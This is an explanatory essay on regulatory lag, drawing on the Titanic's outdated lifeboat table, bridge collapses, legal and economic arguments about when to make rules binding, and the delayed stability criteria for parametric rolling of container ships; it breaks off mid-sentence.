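# Regulatory lag when new kinds of technology outgrow the standards written for earlier designs

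## How a standard falls behind the designs it covers

A safety standard is a set of requirements that a product must meet before anyone may sell it or put it into service. Engineers and officials have long written standards for ships, bridges and aircraft, and lawmakers have recently begun to write them for artificial intelligence. They can only work from the products and accidents they know, so when manufacturers introduce a product with different dangers, the old requirements may still apply without addressing those dangers. A design class is a group of products whose shared features give them different hazards from earlier products. Regulatory lag is the time from when a new design class enters use until there are binding rules that fit its hazards.

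Part of the lag comes from the form of the rules. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) compares two ways of keeping people from falling off a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high at the edge, while a goal-based rule requires only that people not fall over and leaves the means open. The paper argues that prescriptive rules are "a distillation of past experience" and fix the best practice of the year they were written, so they can stop a firm from adopting a better method. Penny and colleagues were presenting their own goal-based rules for air traffic software, so they had a reason to favour that approach, but their criticism of prescriptive rules is hard to fault.

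Standards come to reflect old designs in several ways. The simplest is through size classes. A table sets requirements by size, and its last row ends in "and upwards", so everything above that size has the same requirements, however large it is.

Test conditions also rest on assumptions. Before the Passerelle Solferino, a Paris footbridge, opened in 1999, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal any tendency to sway, but it still swayed on opening day and had to close. The engineer Henry Petroski, writing in American Scientist (2004), traced the problem to the sideways push of people walking, which comes at half the frequency of their vertical footfall. Once the deck moved, walkers fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more. Footbridge designers had not accounted for this sideways force, which had given no cause for concern on earlier footbridges.

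Other standards use formulas that their writers fitted to past accidents. The writers might compare ships that capsized with ships that did not, and draw a line between the two groups. The line works for hulls that resemble the sample and fail in the same way. A ship on the safe side may still be vulnerable to parametric rolling, which is violent rolling that builds up when passing waves raise and lower a ship's stability in rhythm with its roll.

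A new design can also have hazards that no earlier design had. During the Second World War, welded Liberty ships broke up in conditions that would not have threatened their riveted predecessors, according to a paper from AISC (2006), the American steel construction institute. Someone writing a standard with only riveted hulls to go by had little reason to include a test for such breakups.

### The lifeboat table of 1894

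The British lifeboat rules in force when the Titanic sank were written for much smaller ships. In March 1894 the Board of Trade, the department responsible for merchant shipping, issued a table that set the number and capacity of lifeboats by a ship's gross tonnage. The highest class, "10,000 and upwards", required 16 boats under davits (the cranes that lower them) with a capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. The Titanic, at 46,328 tons, therefore fell under the same requirement as a 10,000-ton ship. The largest emigrant steamer afloat in 1894, the Lucania, measured 12,952 tons, and Lord Mersey, the judge who investigated the sinking, supposed that officials had seen no need to extend the table further. His account is in his 1912 report for the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, under the heading *Board of Trade's Administration*.

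If the boats under davits could not hold everyone, an emigrant ship of the Titanic's size had to carry three-quarters more boat capacity than the 5,500 cubic feet the table required. That raised the minimum to 9,625 cubic feet, or 962 places at 10 cubic feet a person. The Inquiry's *Account of the Saving and Rescue of Those Who Survived* lists fourteen lifeboats for 65 people each, two emergency boats for 40 and four collapsible boats for 47, which comes to 1,178 places. This was more than a fifth above the legal minimum, but enough for just over half of the 2,201 people aboard and a third of the 3,547 the ship could lawfully have carried.

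The 1894 table itself replaced an outdated standard. Under an Act of 1855, no ship needed boats for more than 216 people, and in 1886 a committee of Board officials complained that a steamer could leave with 1,200 aboard and still comply. The top class then was "1,500 tons and upwards". Officials replaced it with a higher class that was also open-ended, and ships outgrew that too.

Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, gave the Inquiry plausible reasons why no rows had been added for eighteen years. The Atlantic trade had the safest record in the world, and he thought it wrong for the state to impose rules on it while that record stayed clean. He argued that bigger ships were stronger and had better watertight compartments. In his view, sixteen boats and the supplementary ones were as many as a crew could launch quickly without cluttering the decks, and more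 boats would mean carrying extra crew unnecessarily. He added that the companies had agreed on routes that reduced the risk of collision and avoided ice and fog, that wireless had spread through the fleet since 1901, and that owners were already fitting more boats than the law required. The sinking had not changed his mind, and in the Inquiry's *Testimony of Sir Alfred Chalmers* he called the boat capacity of a 10,000-ton ship sufficient for a 50,000-ton one "for all practical purposes".

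Mersey found this argument strong but held that it did not justify the delay. Some owners had shown by their conduct that they thought the requirement too low, and the Board had started to revise it before Chalmers retired. The clean record was also weak evidence because it came from smaller ships. The largest liners before the Titanic's sister ship Olympic were about 31,000 tons, and Chalmers himself called the step to 45,000 "rather a jump". An inspector had reasoned in much the same way in 1846 when he passed the Dee Bridge, an iron railway bridge that collapsed the next year. He disliked the design but, by Petroski's account, virtually admitted that he approved it because so many like it were standing.

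Chalmers told the Inquiry that referring the scale to an advisory committee would yield fewer boats than owners provided voluntarily, and he could point to a case from the year before. In February 1911, after questions in Parliament, the Board asked its officers for a longer scale, and its principal ship surveyor, Mr Archer, drew up the most demanding one. The Board then consulted its Merchant Shipping Advisory Committee, which proposed a table ending in another open-ended row, "45,000 and upwards", and an exemption from the additional boats for ships with efficient watertight compartments and wireless. Mersey reprinted the proposal in the Inquiry's *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*. The Titanic had wireless and probably had the required compartments, in which case she could have sailed legally under the proposal with 830 places, fewer than the 1894 rules already required. The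 Board never put the proposal into effect.

| Basis | Boat places for a ship of the Titanic's size |
|---|---|
| Act of 1855, maximum for any ship | 216 |
| Rules of 1894 | 962 |
| Rules of 1894, with the allowance for watertight compartments (never claimed) | 756 |
| Archer's proposal, February 1911 | 2,493 |
| Archer's proposal, with his allowance for compartments | 1,750 |
| Advisory Committee's proposal, July 1911 | 1,452 |
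| Advisory Committee's proposal, with compartments and wireless | 830 |
| Boats fitted | 1,178 |
| People aboard | 2,201 |
| Lawful maximum aboard | 3,547 |

The gap between 1,178 and 2,201 does not show how many deaths were avoidable. Mersey remarked during the hearings that the boats had left far from full, and Chalmers thought fewer boats might have saved just as many people. The rules changed anyway. On 5 September 1912 the Board published draft rules that required lifeboat places for everyone aboard. Mersey had advised counting people instead of tons, and a rule of that sort still works when ships grow. Shipowners fought the draft, partly because the weight of so many boats on the top deck would make some ships unstable. Their spokesman also told the House of Commons (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 October 1912*, 1912) that the old rules had provided boats or rafts for everyone on 90 per cent of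 British ships in the foreign-going passenger and emigrant trade. If he was right, the standard fitted nearly the whole fleet but failed on the newest and largest ships, a failure that an average across the fleet would not reveal.

### Three intervals

A single figure for regulatory lag mixes up delays that have different causes. It helps to split it into three intervals:

- from entry into use to recognised hazard, when the people responsible for safety learn that the design can fail in a way the existing rules do not cover;
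- from recognised hazard to guidance, when an authority publishes advice on living with the hazard;
- from guidance to binding criteria, when designs have to pass a test for it.

Recognizing that a standard has fallen behind takes evidence, which is scarce while few of the new products are in use. For guidance to appear, an authority has to be willing to publish before it is sure. Binding criteria require a test that designers can run and governments will enforce.

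Liners began to outgrow the lifeboat table in about 1894, but the Board did not take up the question until February 1911, some seventeen years later. It issued no guidance, and the owners' voluntary practice took the place of guidance. Draft binding rules came about a year and a half after the Board's first circular and less than five months after the sinking.

These dates are less certain than they look. The officials of 1886 had already called the boats on emigrant steamers "quite inadequate". A House of Commons Select Committee appointed in 1887 wanted ships to carry enough boats and other apparatus for everyone aboard in moderate weather. In 1904, Chalmers's superior consulted him specially about the rules. If recognition came in 1886, officials knew of the hazard before the giant liners existed and the whole delay was a failure to act, whereas if it came in 1911, most of the delay looks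 like ignorance. Any figure for lag depends on a similar judgement about who had recognised what.

### From advice to binding rules

Authorities have four main instruments for the later part of the sequence, and the instruments differ in whom they oblige.

Operational guidance, the weakest measure, is non-binding advice on how to use a product safely without changing its design. It is meant for the operator, such as a ship's captain who should change speed or heading in certain seas. An operator who ignores it breaks no rule, though a court or an insurer may consider this after an accident. Guidance requires nothing of the manufacturer, so an authority can issue it quickly, but the hazard remains in the product and safety depends on the operator paying attention at a dangerous moment.

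Criteria are tests, usually numerical, that a design must pass. An authority publishes interim criteria for trial use before anyone has to meet them. Designers who volunteer to run the tests can report their results, and the authority can adjust the numbers. A design that fails the interim criteria may still go into service. If few designers volunteer, the authority has few results on which to base revisions.

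When the general rules do not cover one of a product's features, the regulator can write a special condition that the manufacturer must meet to get approval. Aviation authorities do this for new aircraft. Each special condition applies to only one product, so the regulator has to spot the same feature in a rival's product and write another condition for it.

Binding rules apply to every product within their scope. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* defines a regulation as "a binding command, not a voluntary guideline". The command's force usually comes from the power to refuse permission. In 1912 a surveyor had to declare that a passenger ship met the requirements before the Board of Trade issued its certificate, and an emigration officer then had to clear the ship to leave port.

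A binding rule can be prescriptive, or it can be a performance-based standard, which states the required result and leaves the design open. The National Academies add two broader types: general duties backed by liability, and rules that require a firm to run a system for managing its own risks. European law also has harmonised standards, which are technical standards. Once one is officially referenced, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A firm may ignore the standard, but must then show compliance another way.

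Regulatory instruments don't help where the law gives the regulator no authority. Mersey's advisers told him that further subdivision of the Titanic's hull would probably have kept her afloat longer. But he found in the Inquiry's *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels* that the Board of Trade apparently had no power to exercise real supervision over subdivision.

### A new class or a larger version

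Whether a regulator uses any of these instruments depends on an early judgement about whether the product is new in kind or a larger or better version of an old one. A larger version has the same hazards as its predecessors, perhaps to a greater degree, and an extra row in the table may be enough. A new design class can fail in a way that the existing tests do not measure. The Titanic is a borderline case by that definition. Officials had described the same hazard in 1886, that a ship could carry more people than its boats had places for, but the scale of the hazard had since changed.

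But a design can outgrow its standard simply by getting bigger. In *The 30 year failure cycle*, the forensic engineer Sean Brady describes a 1977 study by Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker of prominent bridge collapses from 1847 to about 1970. The engineers had provided the strength that accepted methods required, but as spans grew, a factor that hardly mattered in early, smaller bridges became decisive and brought a new, unintended type of behaviour. The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge, which wind destroyed in 1940, was more than twice as slender in plan as the George Washington Bridge of 1931, and its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000. Investigators concluded that its design followed the accepted practice of the time.

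This is much easier to see afterwards. The collapses had come roughly thirty years apart, and in the 1990s Petroski expected the next around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge. By 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically. He then counted the swaying footbridges as fulfilling the prediction, though a sceptic could fairly say he had changed the prediction to fit events.

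Companies also dispute the line because money depends on it. Biber, Light and colleagues (2017), in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, study new business models more than new physical hazards, but the same incentives apply. They argue that rules assume an activity takes a certain form, and that a newcomer can upset those rules in four ways. In an End-run, the newcomer claims that the rules do not cover it. In an Exemption, it grows large inside an exception meant for small cases. In a Gap, no rules exist, and in a Solution, the old rules obstruct something better. Uber will present its service as a Solution, while taxi companies will call it an End-run. A claim that something is new can therefore be a bid for lighter rules just as easily as a warning that stricter ones are due. Not every upheaval creates a mismatch with the rules. Giant chain stores ruined many small shops,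 but ordinary building permits and zoning could handle them.

The same dispute has arisen in the regulation of frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to identify the largest models, much as the Board of Trade used tonnage for ships. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). An AI agent pursues a task over many steps by using software tools with little human direction. An agent and a chatbot can run on the same model, with identical training compute, but only the agent can delete files or send a payment.

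## Arguments and a simple model on when to make rules binding

After an authority accepts that a product belongs to a new design class, it must decide when to make rules binding. If it acts early, it has little evidence about the hazards, but if it waits for evidence, the product may already be in use everywhere and its makers ready to fight the rules. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the passage. One of his examples was the car. A government could easily have changed how people built and used cars in 1908, but nobody could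 have predicted the air pollution then.

Regulators have succeeded in controlling some technologies, although the dilemma, taken literally, would make that impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes, most of them involving new products with familiar risks. A new engine, for example, still gives off pollutants that chemists understand. Regulators still acted late, and began cleaning up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but they did catch up. The article counts catching up as a success only if nature does not suffer sudden or permanent damage in the meantime.

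Civil aviation and nuclear power did well for a different reason. Their operators are technically competent and run standardised or closely watched equipment, and engineers can build in several layers of protection so that a single failure does not cause a disaster. The article's hard cases are newly identified causes of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and loosely defined capabilities that spread into many uses.

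This helps to sort cases, but knowing the hazard doesn't guarantee action, as the long neglect of the lifeboat table showed.

Collingridge also proposed remedies, though Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers have mostly ignored them. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes, and stop any one technology from becoming too entrenched to change. A system of many small units is easier to correct than one made up of a few very large units that need specialised infrastructure. These remedies affect what gets built, whereas most of the later debate takes the technology as given and is about which legal instrument to use and when.

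### The case for staying informal

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *Agency Threats* (2011) that an agency facing a fast-changing industry can do better by threatening firms than by making rules. He defines a threat as a speech, warning letter or private meeting in which officials tell firms what conduct they may act against. A threat therefore goes further than operational guidance, and Wu excludes mere guidelines from his definition.

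Wu argues that an agency's alternatives to a threat are poor. It could make a rule based on badly developed facts, wait through a long court review and then live with the result for years. Or it could do nothing and give up any public influence over the industry during what may be its formative period. With a threat, the agency can tell firms at once what it wants without fixing it in law. He limits the argument to conditions of "high uncertainty" and says informal methods are much harder to justify in settled industries.

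Jerry Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, calls this a false dilemma. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or send investigators. It can also start making a rule and stop if the rule proves unnecessary, and American law allows emergency rules. Brito also worries about officials who give orders without following any predictable procedure. He corrects one of Wu's examples, in which the Federal Trade Commission warned shops about rayon clothing labelled as bamboo. The Commission acted against four manufacturers in August 2009 and wrote to 78 retailers the following January, whereas Wu says the letters led to the formal action against manufacturers. The example is therefore poor evidence of what threats achieve by themselves.

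Brito is right that agencies have more than two choices. But an inquiry takes time, and it gives firms no guidance on how to behave while it runs. Wu's argument therefore still supports a narrower claim, that agencies should say something during the inquiry.

In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Adam Thierer (2022) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a broader case for soft law, meaning guidance documents, industry codes, technical standards, private certification and other measures that are harder to enforce than legislation. He starts from the "pacing problem", the growing gap between what technology can do and what governments can keep up with. Congress has little time, and technology bills rank low among its priorities. When it does act, the resulting rules tend to stay in place. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the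 consultancy Deloitte, according to which 68 per cent of federal regulations had never been updated and 17 per cent had been updated only once. Soft law is easier to change, and recalls and lawsuits remain available if something goes wrong. According to Winter and Bullock in *Radical Optionality*, Thierer makes a similar argument about AI.

The Deloitte figure should be interpreted carefully, since a regulation can go unrevised because it still works. But the figure does support the weaker claim that an authority shouldn't count on correcting an early mistake.

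Thierer's exceptions are a bigger problem for his argument. He accepts precautionary restraints where the alleged harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, or directly threatens life and limb. Early in a technology's development, nobody can tell whether a harm is highly probable, which is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. Ship and aircraft standards also routinely cover direct threats to life and limb. His argument therefore fits online platforms, his main subject, much better than a vessel that might capsize.

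### Guidance as a short prelude

In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, which compares two American agencies, Nathan Cortez (2014) accepts that regulators can begin with threats and guidance, provided that something binding follows soon. He worries that firms and officials will get used to a tentative first position, and that it will then usually take a tragedy or some other massive failure to reopen the question.

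The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had to deal with computerised devices about twenty-five years before Cortez wrote. It took roughly the approach that Wu would later recommend. Its statements became outdated as computing changed, and Cortez judges that they did more harm than good.

Later FDA software guidance has also been slow to appear. In 2005 the agency finalised guidance on what makers should submit about their software. It took 16 years to publish a draft replacement, after missing a target in 2019. A lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in FDA Issues Long-Awaited Draft Software Guidance* called that "an eternity" for software. McCarty (2022) reported in *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* that guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions took six years and two drafts after the relevant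 Act of Congress. The FDA also withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of software devices in January 2026, according to BioWorld's *Regulatory, Medical technology*. These documents supplemented binding device law, so they differ from the bare threats that Wu defends. But they suggest that a light procedure for changing a text is not enough to make an agency keep it up to date.

Cortez's favourable example is the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) Internet policy. In 2004 the FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, gave a speech telling the industry to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the freedom to use applications of one's choice. The FCC later turned the policy into binding regulation, which is what Cortez thinks should happen to a threat.

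Brito tells the same history less admiringly. The year after the speech, the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked Internet calls. It closed the case in return for a "voluntary" payment of $15,000, although no rule forbade the conduct. The FCC then put its principles into a policy statement and in 2008 enforced them against Comcast, a much larger company. Comcast went to court, and in 2010 the judges held that the FCC had no jurisdiction over the service. The FCC issued binding rules later that year, and Verizon challenged those too.

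The FCC case, Cortez's model of a short prelude, lasted about six years and included a defeat in court. It still did better than the FDA's approach on his main test, because the FCC did eventually move beyond threats. But two agencies are a small sample, and they differed in much besides their use of threats. A public quarrel over net neutrality kept attention on the FCC's issue, while few voters have ever taken an interest in medical software.

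Cortez adds that agencies worried about acting too soon can adjust their ordinary tools, for example through timing rules or different methods of enforcement. A binding rule could lapse after five years unless the agency renews it.

### Bans, courts and required results

Cortez relies on the agency to turn its guidance into binding rules in time. Matthew Wansley, in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), thinks American agencies predictably won't. Before an agency can make a rule, it must publish a proposal, answer the comments, weigh costs against benefits and prepare to defend the result in court. Each step requires information that nobody has about a new technology. Firms can add to the agency's work by flooding it with comments, knowing that a court may strike down the rule if the agency fails to answer them. The agency therefore waits while the industry grows, organises and gains customers.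 By the time there is enough evidence to justify a rule, there is no longer enough political support to make one. Wansley's main examples are fracking and e-cigarettes.

His remedy is to give agencies two linked powers. Agencies could organise experiments with a risky new technology, randomised where possible, and temporarily ban or limit its use outside the experiments. The ban would protect the public, protect the validity of the experiments and stop the industry from becoming entrenched. When the experiments ended, the agency would have to start making a rule or lift the ban.

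This answers both halves of Collingridge's dilemma, which no other proposal in this debate quite does. The drawback is that people go without a product that may be harmless. Wansley also acknowledges that randomised experiments may be impossible or unethical for catastrophic risks, that some harms take decades to appear, which is too long for a temporary ban, and that experiments can't settle disagreements about values. The full scheme would need a new statute, and he thought Congress had a minimal chance of passing one.

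Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues for much less new regulation, because the general law of negligence, contract, fraud and crime can already deal with most new technology. Fraud, for example, is illegal whatever technology is used to commit it. On his reading of history, people respond to a new technology first with wonder, then with fear, and then with legislation, as they did in some form with the printing press, elevators and comic books. Laws written for one technology can lock in its early designs, and large firms help to write them in ways that keep out competitors. Dickinson also objects to using guidance instead, which he says agencies do to avoid the procedures that make rulemaking transparent and accountable.

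General law has an advantage over a standard that names a design, because a duty to take reasonable care applies to any ship. But courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, and a claimant has to show who caused it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that the benefits of innovation tend to be concrete and immediate, while the harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and shared by many people. Harms of that kind are hard to sue over. Wansley also objects that leaving matters to the market and the courts gives an industry time to entrench itself. Dickinson accepts that the law should sometimes change, though rarely and in general terms, but it is hard to say how anyone would recognise such a case in time.

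Performance-based standards are another way to avoid naming designs. In principle, a standard that specifies no design does not become outdated when designs change. Mersey's advice to count people instead of tons shows the appeal of this approach.

Such a rule works because anyone can count passengers and seats. For most hazards, someone has to turn the desired result into a test, and that test can reintroduce assumptions about design. The test with dancers on the Solferino footbridge missed the problem in this way. A correct rule that a bridge must not sway dangerously would have changed nothing. Performance-based standards remove the lag where the authority knows how to measure the hazard, but they help much less where a new class fails in a way nobody has thought to measure.

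### Waiting in order to learn

All these positions depend on guesses about how quickly people learn what a new class of technology can do. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this learning mathematically. They have generative AI in mind, but the model's structure is not specific to it.

In their model, each sector can use an old technology or a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out, at an unknown date, to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Some sectors will then be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality. Nobody can tell beforehand whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. In their example, the initial probability is 20 per cent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. Their formula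 then gives a probability of about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40.

A planner who cares about everyone's welfare should move a sector to the new technology when

gain > μ × λ × η × loss.

The gain is what the sector would add this year by switching. On the other side of the comparison, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss is all the damage the sector would suffer in later years if the disaster arrived and it couldn't switch back, discounted to the present. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the gain rises, so sectors switch one after another, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later.

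When damages are large, a technology that improves more quickly should, surprisingly, eventually spread more slowly. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, because the damage grows with quality. It also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. This holds only if damages are at least as large as everything the sector produces with the new technology. With smaller damages, the faster-growing technology should spread sooner.

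Private firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this exactly, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the damages. A single tax on all sectors can slow adoption without changing the order in which firms adopt, and that order may be wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman show that an authority can also improve the outcome by barring adoption in the sectors with the most to lose until the risk has fallen, while leaving the others free to adopt. That would be a binding rule made before the facts are known, which Wu and Thierer advise against.

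The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that people learn about the danger simply as time passes, at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) instead assumes that people discover harm only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. People then learn nothing by delaying, and adopting quickly can be the cautious choice if they can later stop using the technology.

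Suppose that in Gans's two-period model the benefit is 10, the possible damage is 40, and the second period has a weight of 0.9. A planner who ignored learning would adopt the technology only if the probability of harm were below 25 per cent. A planner who could learn from use and then withdraw the technology would adopt it at any probability up to about 39 per cent. (The formula for this threshold in Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign where his own payoffs give a plus, and the 39 per cent figure uses the plus.) If adoption is irreversible, the planner should adopt fully only when the probability is below about 15 per cent.

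The right assumption depends on the hazard. Laboratory tests can identify a toxic material before anyone sells it, but the fault in the Solferino footbridge became apparent when the public walked on it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people may learn something from early use, and suggest trying a technology in a few sectors first, which is similar to Wansley's experiments.

### A worked example

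A smaller model with invented numbers allows a direct comparison of guidance and binding rules. Suppose a new class of designs yields benefits worth 10 a year, but has a 0.2 probability of containing a flaw that causes harm worth 40 a year. The expected harm is 0.2 × 40 = 8 a year, so if the authority does nothing, the expected net benefit is 10 − 8 = 2 a year.

A binding rule costs 3 a year, removes the harm completely and is never repealed. The net benefit is therefore 10 − 3 = 7 a year, whether or not the flaw exists.

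Guidance costs 1 a year and prevents a share g of the harm, from 0 if operators ignore it to 1 if it works perfectly. Expected harm falls to 8(1 − g), so guidance yields 10 − 1 − 8(1 − g) = 1 + 8g. This is better than doing nothing only if g is above one-eighth, and it equals the rule's yield only when g reaches three-quarters. Comparisons of ship guidance with real accidents offer some evidence on realistic values of g.

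For any lower g, the rule is better in every year of uncertainty, so any advantage of guidance must come from later years. Suppose that after L years everyone knows whether the flaw exists. If it doesn't (probability 0.8), the authority drops the guidance and gets the full 10 a year. If it does (probability 0.2), the authority makes the rule and gets 7. The average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4 a year. An authority that made the rule at the start still gets 7. The difference of 2.4 is the 3 a year lost under the rule, multiplied by the 0.8 probability that the rule wasn't needed.

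Now let N be the number of years after the facts are known. Making the rule at once yields 7 × (L + N) in total. Starting with guidance yields (1 + 8g) × L during the learning and 9.4 × N afterwards. Subtracting one from the other shows that guidance first wins if

L(6 − 8g) < 2.4N.

The left side is what society loses by relying on guidance while it learns, and the right side is what it saves later by avoiding an unnecessary rule. The table shows how much better it is to start with guidance than to impose a rule immediately when the whole period lasts 25 years. Negative values mean the immediate rule is better.

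| Years of learning (L) | Years afterwards (N) | g = 0 | g = 0.25 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 18 | 28 | 38 | 48 |
| 10 | 15 | −24 | −4 | 16 | 36 |
| 20 | 5 | −108 | −68 | −28 | 12 |

The immediate rule yields 175 over the 25 years in every case. Issuing guidance first yields 191 if the guidance prevents half the harm and learning takes ten years, but 147 if learning takes twenty. Even guidance that prevents no harm yields more than the immediate rule if learning takes less than about seven years, although doing nothing would then be slightly better because it saves the cost of the guidance.

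The result depends heavily on the assumption that the authority never repeals the rule. If it reliably dropped an unnecessary rule once the facts were known, the early rule would also yield 9.4 a year from then on, and issuing guidance first would be better only if g were above 0.75. Thierer's figures on regulations that nobody updates therefore support his case more than the speed of technology does. They also strengthen the case for rules that expire, which would address the problem directly. Even then, if the rule prevents all the harm, nobody may ever find out whether the flaw was there, and the authority would have no reason to let the rule lapse.

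The example also assumes that the authority acts when it discovers a flaw, a step that Cortez says the FDA missed. With ten years of learning and g = 0.5, guidance leads by 16 if the authority does act. If the flaw exists and the authority leaves the guidance in place, society gets 10 − 1 − 20 = −11 a year instead of 7, a loss of 18 a year for fifteen years. Since the probability of a flaw is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2 × 18 × 15 = 54. A chance of about 30 per cent that the authority fails to act is therefore enough to eliminate the lead.

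Irreversible harm shifts the result in the same direction. In the example, a rule can remove the flaw completely at any time, but in practice products already sold may stay in service for decades. If more than 30 per cent of the yearly harm continues after a late rule, the years after learning are worth less than the 7 an early rule would have secured. Issuing guidance first then does worse than an early rule in both periods unless g is above 0.75.

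The same arithmetic applies to other proposals. Under Wansley's ban, the new class yields nothing while the experiments run and 9.4 a year afterwards. If the experiments take three years, the total over 25 years is about 207, not counting the cost of the experiments, which is more than both 191 and 175. If they take seven, the total is about 169 and the immediate rule is better. For a performance-based standard, suppose that compliance costs 1 a year for a harmless design, which only has to be shown to be safe, and the full 3 for a flawed one. The standard then yields 8.6 a year from the start, or 215 in total, but only if someone can write a test for a flaw that nobody has yet identified.

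The 0.2 probability of a flaw is the easiest figure to dispute. A rule that costs 3 a year and prevents losses of 40 a year if there is one is better than doing nothing when that probability is above 7.5 per cent. An authority that puts it at 20 per cent will want to act, while a manufacturer that puts it at 5 per cent will call the rule a waste. With few of the products in service, there may be no evidence to show which of them is right. The model also adds everyone's gains and losses together, although the passengers who would drown and the owners who would pay for the rule are usually different people.

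## Container ships: from guidance for captains to interim stability criteria

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) issued guidance on parametric rolling and later learned much more about it, but still hasn't made a binding rule. The IMO is the United Nations agency through which governments agree on safety rules for ships. Specialist sub-committees draft its texts, and its Maritime Safety Committee approves them. The new design in this case was the post-Panamax container ship, which is too wide for the original locks of the Panama Canal. Owners began to operate these ships in about 1988. In 1998, one of them lost much of its deck cargo while rolling violently in waves from ahead. In October 2026, almost 28 years later, new ships did not have to meet any binding international criterion for that motion.

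### What the older criteria measure

A ship's weight acts downwards through its centre of gravity, and the water pushes upwards through the centre of the ship's underwater volume. When the ship leans, the underwater volume shifts towards the low side, so the two forces no longer line up and together turn the ship back upright. The horizontal distance between them is the righting lever (GZ). The metacentric height (GM) measures how fast this lever grows over the first few degrees of lean. The larger the GM, the more strongly the ship resists leaning and the faster it rolls.

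The older criteria set minimum values for these quantities. A designer calculates the righting lever at each angle for a ship at rest in still water, then checks the resulting curve against the minimums. For example, GM must be at least 0.15 metres, and the lever must reach at least 0.20 metres at an angle of 30 degrees or more.

These numbers came from accident records. In his 1939 doctoral thesis, the Finnish engineer Jaakko Rahola compared the righting levers of ships that had capsized with those of ships that had sailed safely. An IMO working group did the same in the 1960s, as IMO's *Explanatory Notes to the International Code on Intact Stability, 2008* (2008) describe. Governments sent records of 106 casualties, 38 of them fishing vessels, and data on 110 ships with a safe record. The group plotted the two sets against each other, as Rahola had done, and also looked for the value of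 each quantity that best separated them. For cargo ships, the best dividing line for the lever at 30 degrees was 0.22 metres. About 78 per cent of the casualties fell below it and about 78 per cent of the safe ships above it. IMO rounded the results and published them in 1968 as resolution A.167, a recommendation for passenger and cargo ships under 100 metres long.

IMO acknowledges in its notes that Rahola's method rests partly on intuition and leaves room for arbitrary judgement. A second analysis in 1985, with 166 casualties, broadly confirmed the first, but most of those ships were under 60 metres long, and 72 per cent of the accidents happened in restricted waters, in estuaries or along the coast. The working group knew that a ship's righting lever changes as it sails through waves, but decided that the still-water curve was the only practical basis for a rule, which was probably true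 in the 1960s.

Critics objected that A.167 had no statistical basis for ships over 100 metres. IMO responded in 1985 by adding the weather criterion, a test that doesn't depend on casualty statistics in the same way. To pass, a ship that has lost all power and lies side-on to severe wind and waves must have enough righting energy to survive a gust at the worst moment of its roll. A ship under way with waves from behind can capsize more easily than that, but IMO left this danger to guidance for captains. Neither the criteria nor the procedures in that guidance covered a large ship heading into the waves.

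### How waves from ahead can make a ship roll

Waves from dead ahead push a ship up and down and make it pitch, but they don't push it sideways. They can still make it roll, because they change its stability as they pass.

A container ship's sides are vertical amidships, but its bow flares outwards and its stern is wide and shallow, which gives more room for containers on deck. When a wave trough is amidships, the crests at the bow and stern cover the flared parts of the hull. The ship is then wider on average at the waterline than in still water, which makes it more stable. When a crest moves amidships, the ends come out of the water, the waterline there narrows and the ship becomes less stable. The effect is greatest when the waves are about as long as the ship.

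If the ship is leaning slightly to starboard as a crest passes amidships, the extra stability in the next trough swings it upright faster than it would swing in still water. As the ship leans to port, the next crest weakens its resistance to rolling, and it leans further than before. The following trough then swings it back. Two waves pass during each complete roll, so the rolling builds up when the ship meets waves at intervals of about half its natural roll period, the time it takes to roll from one side to the other and back.

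France, Levadou and colleagues (2001), in *An Investigation of Head-Sea Parametric Rolling*, set out the simplest equation for this motion, which can be written

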